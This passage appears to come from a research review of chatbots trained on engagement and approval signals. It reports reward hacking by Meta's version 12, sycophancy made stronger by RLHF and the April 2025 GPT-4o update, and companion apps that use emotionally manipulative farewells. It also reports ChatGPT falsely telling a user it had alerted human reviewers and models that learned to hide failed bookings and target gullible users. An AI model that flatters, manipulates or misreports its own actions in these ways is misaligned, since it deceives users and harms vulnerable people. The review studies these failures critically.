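The team trained reward models on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Chatbot training then maximises the score a reward model gives. Of the reward models whose accuracy Nie and colleagues report, the last agreed with annotators on 75% of comparisons from logged conversations and 65% of those from live chats, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy is limited partly because people disagree about what is engaging. In a side experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies independently. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed close to 59% when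 the team tested the model against the choice of one annotator picked at random.

The team first used the scores for rejection sampling. For each prompt, they picked the most suitable of several models to write a set of candidate replies, then trained the new chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring one. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores further, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Training scored only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so it did not account for how a chat would unfold. A model trained on prompts from users of the latest version beat one trained on older prompts by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Access to recent conversations therefore probably gives a company with millions of users an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy.

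Finally, the team ran a seven-day A/B test of the new version against the one in use. It also computed a win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. It did this separately for conversations from ordinary users and for conversations from internal testers. These are the results for the eight versions released after launch:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
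|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

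Breadth and depth each rose in seven of the eight versions, but not in the same seven. Six versions therefore gained on both measures, not seven as Nie and colleagues report. They put the largest gains at 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Five of the gains on each measure were statistically significant.

The gains also include the effects of other changes in each release. Version 9 let characters draw pictures on request, and a separate test estimated that this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unprompted. Even so, depth gains of 11% to 19% in a week are large for a product that was already running, and they suggest that training on engagement judgements raises engagement.

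Training also reduced the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and raised the share with a positive tone from 47% in version 1 to 63%. Version 7 scored 66.6% on a test of basic programming, against 86.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size. Meta may have considered the lower score acceptable because few people ask a fictional character to write code.

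### Why version 12 failed

The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, the highest figure of any version, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. People who used the product sent 2.9% fewer messages, and engagement breadth did not change.

Nie and colleagues diagnose overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply on which the reward model had little data and its high scores were unreliable. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without delivering what it was meant to represent. A truly better model should also have won on internal traffic.

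The team responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest breadth gain. Version 11, before the rule, had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, seems to be a better warning sign than the level of either. However, one failure is not enough to establish how large a gap is harmful.

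In another experiment, correcting the reward failed to stop a chatbot from using more emojis. The team removed emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. Over 120 training steps, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and training amplified this habit.

### What a thumbs-up records

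Rewarding a chatbot for what users do would be simpler than relying on annotators' judgements, which are only a stand-in for usage. Meta's team trained models to predict several user signals, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both of these signals largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model, but the team judged them unsafe to optimise directly with reinforcement learning. It used them only to help rank candidate responses in rejection sampling.

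One reason was timing, as users often ignored a clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the answer that followed. A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups would therefore learn to give long answers instead of asking what the person meant. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which would teach the chatbot to flatter, as GPT-4o did after an April 2025 update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Rates of positive feedback differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. It could also pick up the user's mood from earlier turns and credit the latest reply for it.

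These objections mostly concern the thumbs-up. Earlier work at Meta and New York University gives more direct evidence about continuation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot, along with what users wrote next, to train classifiers that predict different user reactions. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidates for each reply and picked the one a classifier scored highest.

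When Pang and colleagues selected chatbot messages for getting any reply from the user, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Selecting for a joyful reply of at least five words cut those shares to 8.5% and 6%. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot selected for any reply provoked people into answering. Crowdworkers liked its messages no better than BlenderBot's usual ones, but preferred the messages selected for joyful replies to the usual ones by 9.5 percentage points. A reply therefore seems to be a poor sign that the last message was good, since people also reply to object.

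### The chatbot that learned to say "bye"

Another team at Meta did put a user signal directly into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages, but their meaning is fairly clear and they correlated with later use. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

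The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. The model therefore predicted hearts very well for chatbots that had not been trained to raise its score.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each scored by its own reward model. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. They compared the three in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

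| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

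Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only the difference between two scores is meaningful on a Bradley–Terry scale. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline on average, which means raters would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below, which corresponds to about 52%. The moderate version's loss was therefore small, while the aggressive version's was noticeable but not drastic.

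The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also began to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice to chat. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version kept saying goodbye.

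The reward pushed the chatbot towards ending conversations. Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted, so the evidence that they became shorter is indirect, but the chatbot asked fewer questions and kept signing off. This is an odd result, because hearts were chosen as the reward partly because they predicted continued use. They had predicted retention among people using a chatbot that wasn't trained to earn hearts, and Han and colleagues don't report whether retention rose after the chatbot was trained to earn them.

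### Longer conversations or more return visits

Chai, a company whose app lets people chat with AI friends and fictional characters, found that different engagement targets give different results. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) measured conversation length as the average number of messages a user sent per session, and retention as the fraction of new users active on a given day, usually the thirtieth, after their first conversation.

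The researchers' chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and a small reward model picked one. They trained one reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, another to predict whether the user would leave the button for a new reply unpressed, and a third to predict whether both would happen. Each version of the chatbot, including a baseline with no reward model, served a separate group of new users for thirty days.

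| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model with the largest gain in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding bad replies barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much as that model did. The retention estimates have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the lower two rows is less certain than their lead over the first.

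Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and the chatbot with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 17%. A company that wants engagement still has to choose between long sessions, frequent visits and pleased reactions, and replies that increase one may reduce another.

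### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The difference between a longer session and a satisfied user is clearest when somebody tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

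On average, 37.4% of the answers from five of the apps used some form of emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative answers, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other answers implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to respond, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

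To test whether such messages work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a friendly farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those told that the companion wanted to say one more thing before they left sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also worked, with averages between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. The relative increases are large because so few people continue after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

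Statistical tests linked those extra messages to curiosity in the case of the hook, and to anger across the tactics, but not to enjoyment. When the researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. An engagement log would count "I'm leaving now" as another message. In a second experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

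The cruder of these tactics seem likely to drive users away eventually. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion begged the user to stay, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. After the curiosity hook it was 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral farewell. The curiosity hook, the tactic that held people longest, was therefore among the least likely to drive them away, at least after one exposure in an imagined situation. De Freitas's 2026 summary for *The Prompt*, a webinar series from the HBS AI Institute, adds that people are less susceptible to curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate, which gives them a partial defence.

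De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these farewells come from optimisation for engagement, from instructions that developers wrote, or from a side effect of training. Engagement training may not fully explain them. Chai, which had published its method for training on conversation length, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, although its system may have changed a good deal in the two years between the studies. The language models may also have picked up clingy farewells from fiction and role-play. The experiments do show that a company selecting for messages per session would have a reason to keep such farewells once they appeared.

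### The case for engagement

Engagement still has advantages over the obvious alternatives. It can be observed for everyone who uses a product, and it reflects how users choose to spend their own time, which is at least evidence of what they want. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the preferences of the people the chatbot serves. Usage also responds to ordinary product quality. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to Chai's replies, conversations became 3% shorter. Usage data also revealed problems with version 12 of Meta's model, which the reward model had rated highly on user traffic.

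The strongest argument for training on engagement is that people abandon products that are no use to them. Microsoft relied on this with XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014 and optimised for the number of conversational turns per session. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) concede that a chatbot can inflate this number for a while by repeatedly asking what the user means. They argue that users soon tire of this, so they averaged the number over one to six months. They also note that practical skills such as booking tickets shorten conversations at first, because users complete their task, but give people a reason to come back. By this reasoning, much of the trouble with engagement as a measure comes from measuring it over too short a time.

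Measuring engagement over a longer period does help, as Chai's retention results suggest, but it still doesn't show whether people benefit. Shum, He and Li, who also worked on XiaoIce, reported in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) an average of 23 turns per session and a longest session of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. They presented these figures as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives, but a 29-hour conversation might equally be a reason to worry about the user.

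*SAGE* (2026) makes a more careful argument for using engagement signals to improve Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Ash's developers revise its standing instructions, exclude any versions that do worse on tests of safety and flattery, and keep those that bring more people back the next day. They prefer this to tracking symptoms with a standard depression questionnaire, because many users don't fill in questionnaires and those who do may be unrepresentative. A chatbot can't help people over a month if they stop using it after a day, and among Ash's users, more engagement has gone along with greater improvement in depression scores.

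This is close to the most favourable setting for using engagement as a training signal, since the product has a health purpose and somebody has checked usage against symptoms. The link is still a correlation. People who are getting better may find it easier to keep up with the chatbot, and people it doesn't help may leave before anyone measures their symptoms again. Hearts also correlated with retention before Meta trained on them. Ash's developers would have to keep measuring symptoms in people who got different versions, including those who left, to find out whether next-day retention remains a good guide while they optimise it.

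The studies from Meta and Chai did not report even a correlation of this kind. Meta's A/B tests counted days of use and messages over a week, and Chai's retention test tracked whether people came back over a month. De Freitas and colleagues asked about enjoyment, but only as people were leaving. None of these studies measured whether people slept less, felt more or less lonely, saw their friends more or less often, or were later glad they had spent the time. A 19.4% rise in depth could come from people enjoying a story they are writing with a character, or from lonely people staying up later, and Meta's two measures would be the same in both cases. Meta already assigns users to models at random, and Chai has kept groups on the same model for thirty days, so either company could have surveyed its groups at the end and compared the answers.

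## Rewarding models for pleasing users and audiences

Developers train chatbots on approval from annotators and sometimes from users. The main risk is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or endorsing a user without good grounds. Someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan may rate praise higher than a list of problems, and training on such ratings makes the chatbot praise plans more often, whether or not they deserve it.

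### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

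Even a slight preference of this kind matters, because training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another. The standard training objective then gives

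$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original model's replies that agree with the false belief, and $p'$ is the share after training. $\Delta$ is the amount by which the agreeing replies outscore the correcting ones, and $\beta$ is again the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 0.5, and the original model agrees in 20% of its replies. Training raises that share to 29% with $\beta = 1$, 75% with $\beta = 0.2$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.1$. If the original model hardly ever agrees, the share stays small after training unless $\beta$ is very small.

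How strongly raters feel also matters, because a few corrections that nearly everyone recognises as right can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits raters' choices, the reward favours agreement only when the average log-odds of their choosing it over correction are positive. Suppose raters favour the agreeing reply by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, and the correction by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward favours correction.

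Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When a reward model picked the best of several replies, adding candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, where the reward favoured correction.

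Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' own ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on independent annotators' ratings, but they have not tested this.

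Newer evidence suggests that the bias towards agreeable replies varies between preference datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three large datasets of human choices between replies. In one, from Anthropic, people chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. The bias seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and what the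 developer asks them to judge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used users' ratings as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company's engineers built many candidate versions and chose a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct what happened next. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

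The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. However, employees told the *Times* that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

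HH also did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The remaining check was a trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some testers thought the model felt slightly off. But three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company launched HH because users in the A/B test liked it.

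The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

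The A/B test may have measured users' preferences accurately. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and many others may have enjoyed HH as much as the testers had. The test didn't measure whether the praise was deserved.

Returning to the earlier version didn't end the sycophancy either. OpenAI made GG, a version from late March, the default again for hundreds of millions of people because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

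### Reports of harm, and later scores

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the HH update came out, so HH can't have contributed to his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

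Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had his crisis in May, after the rollback. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it assured him that it had alerted human reviewers, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

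Cases like these show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion over many weeks, but not how often this happens or what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT had made worse from people who were already ill.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies on a test designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Scores from different tests aren't comparable because researchers define and grade sycophancy differently.

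The Meta study from October 2026 gave 14 models the same test and found that they still agree too readily when they know something about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement and used an automated grader to judge whether each reply should have pushed back. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different user also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore be more sycophantic than the same model tested without memory.

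### Training on simulated users' approval

Approval can also reward behaviour that is worse than flattery. Williams and Carroll started with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings with a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, then repeated the process with new conversations. They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

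| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit, sometimes with advice |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

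The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning in the therapy setting, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The model trained with 2% susceptible users could single them out, yet it scored no worse than the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who looked only at average scores would have missed the problem. The model could target these users without being told they were gullible, by using other clues in their descriptions.

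Williams and Carroll instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. The experiment therefore depends on the assumption that some real users give similar ratings. Wen and colleagues provided some support for this in 2024, when they found that training on human feedback could make a model better at persuading human evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

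### Conversations that users rate highly

Anthropic's records show how real users rate conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that an exchange could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In some conversations Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution, and in others it wrote dozens of romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

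Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though rates were higher in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The researchers also found small numbers of users who had apparently been harmed. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions and regretted it, for example after sending a message they later felt "wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. This limits what a developer can learn from ratings, however many it collects.

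High ratings don't prove that users prefer to be disempowered. A person may have good reasons for wanting help with a difficult message, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them what they wanted to say. People who click the rating buttons may also not be typical of all users. The share of rated interactions with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who gives ratings could explain some of the increase.

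Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is a better result than users' ratings alone would suggest, but a reward model meant to protect users should have lowered the share.

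### Adverts, campaign messages and posts

A generated advert or social media post has to please an audience that never talks to the model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for such audiences. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who chose between competing versions. The researchers trained each model to imitate the winning versions and, in the variant shown below, to predict the audience's comments on each version. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original material.

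| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Problem checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
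| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also rose for both models. Overall, the problems increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter while the posts became more popular.

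El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and the election figures come from different models. The percentage increases also start from low rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40%, or about four more pitches in every 1,000, while its sales hardly improved. The largest increase, in Qwen's social media posts, is harder to dismiss, although it includes small inventions such as turning "at least 78" deaths into 80. The study compares each model with itself before training, so some of the change might come from retraining in general rather than from the audience's preferences.

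The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same rate as simulated customers.

Meta has trained a model on the behaviour of real audiences. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which suggests variations on an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often run several wordings of the same advert with the same image, so Meta could see which wording people clicked more. The team trained AdLlama's reward model on pairs made from these results instead of on annotators' choices. A penalty on length kept the adverts from growing too long.

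In a ten-week A/B test in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good adverts. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their adverts, which suggests they liked its proposals.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They report only clicks, views and the number of adverts and variations, so the test doesn't show whether the more clickable text was also less accurate. Meta's system has a safeguard that El and Zou's lacked, because an advertiser has to select each version before anyone sees it. But advertisers also benefit from clicks, and may approve an exaggeration that a customer would object to.

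### Feeds of generated video

In autumn 2025, two companies launched TikTok-style feeds of generated video. One of them, Meta, released Vibes in September and said the feed would become more personalised over time. Meta did not name an objective for the personalisation in its launch announcement. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) describes scrolling through the feed for the *New Statesman* in October. Vibes was still running in February 2026, when Meta was testing a separate app for it.

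OpenAI was more explicit when it introduced its Sora app in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), saying that it was not optimising the feed for time spent and had designed the app to encourage people to make videos more than watch them. However, it listed views, likes and comments among the signals that could affect the feed's ranking. Altman also said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better, and that if they did not, OpenAI would change the app or close it.

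OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch, so only its earliest users could have looked back over six months. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that Altman became hooked on TikTok while studying it for Sora. The article attributes Sora's closure to computing costs, although its headline implies that Altman's experience with TikTok was the reason. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes the closure as part of cuts to "server-intensive" side projects. The closure is therefore not evidence that a feed optimised for creativity fails, or that users regretted the time they spent on it.

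### Which fixes have been tested

Developers can reply that these are tuning errors. OpenAI gave one signal too much weight, recognised the problem within two days and later released a model that flattered people less. Mathematically, training amplifies agreement only when the reward favours it, which supports part of this reply.

One proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the reward gap and keep agreement at its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this form changes the trained model as little as possible while stopping sycophancy from rising, but they have not trained a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that subtracting an agreement score reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several replies. The penalty requires a way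 to detect replies that agree with a user who is wrong. If the detector is imperfect, a chatbot trained against it may learn to agree in ways it misses.

Williams and Carroll also tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, which made the problem harder to see. They then tested having another language model remove conversations with harmful replies before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

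Developers could also change who supplies the ratings. The small gap in Community Alignment suggests that a broader pool of annotators might help. Based on a comparison of existing datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. Changes to training data may not remove the extra agreement that appears when a chatbot is given a user's profile.

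OpenAI's remaining fixes were promises to add tests for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a release over its behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The last promise would have stopped HH only if managers had trusted their testers over the usage figures. Managers again had a commercial reason to favour the usage figures by October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that included a growth target.

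## What chatbot use does to wellbeing

Researchers have begun to measure directly how chatbot use affects loneliness, mood and social contact. In experiments lasting up to a month, the average effects of general-purpose chatbots have mostly been small or undetectable. The results also depend on what each experiment compares chatbot use with, which may be a different chatbot, a different topic, a diary, another person or almost no chatbot use.

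### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first month-long trials of chatbot use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

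People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier answers. But the researchers randomised the voice and the topic, not the time spent, so spending more time may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't account for that. The trial also included little heavy use, with participants averaging 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaging under 28.

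The comparisons between voice and text are hard to interpret. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent chatting. But voice made people chat for longer, around six minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so the adjustment undoes some of the randomisation. At six minutes a day, it compares typical voice users with text users who are keener than most. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. Since every participant used ChatGPT, the time of year could explain both changes.

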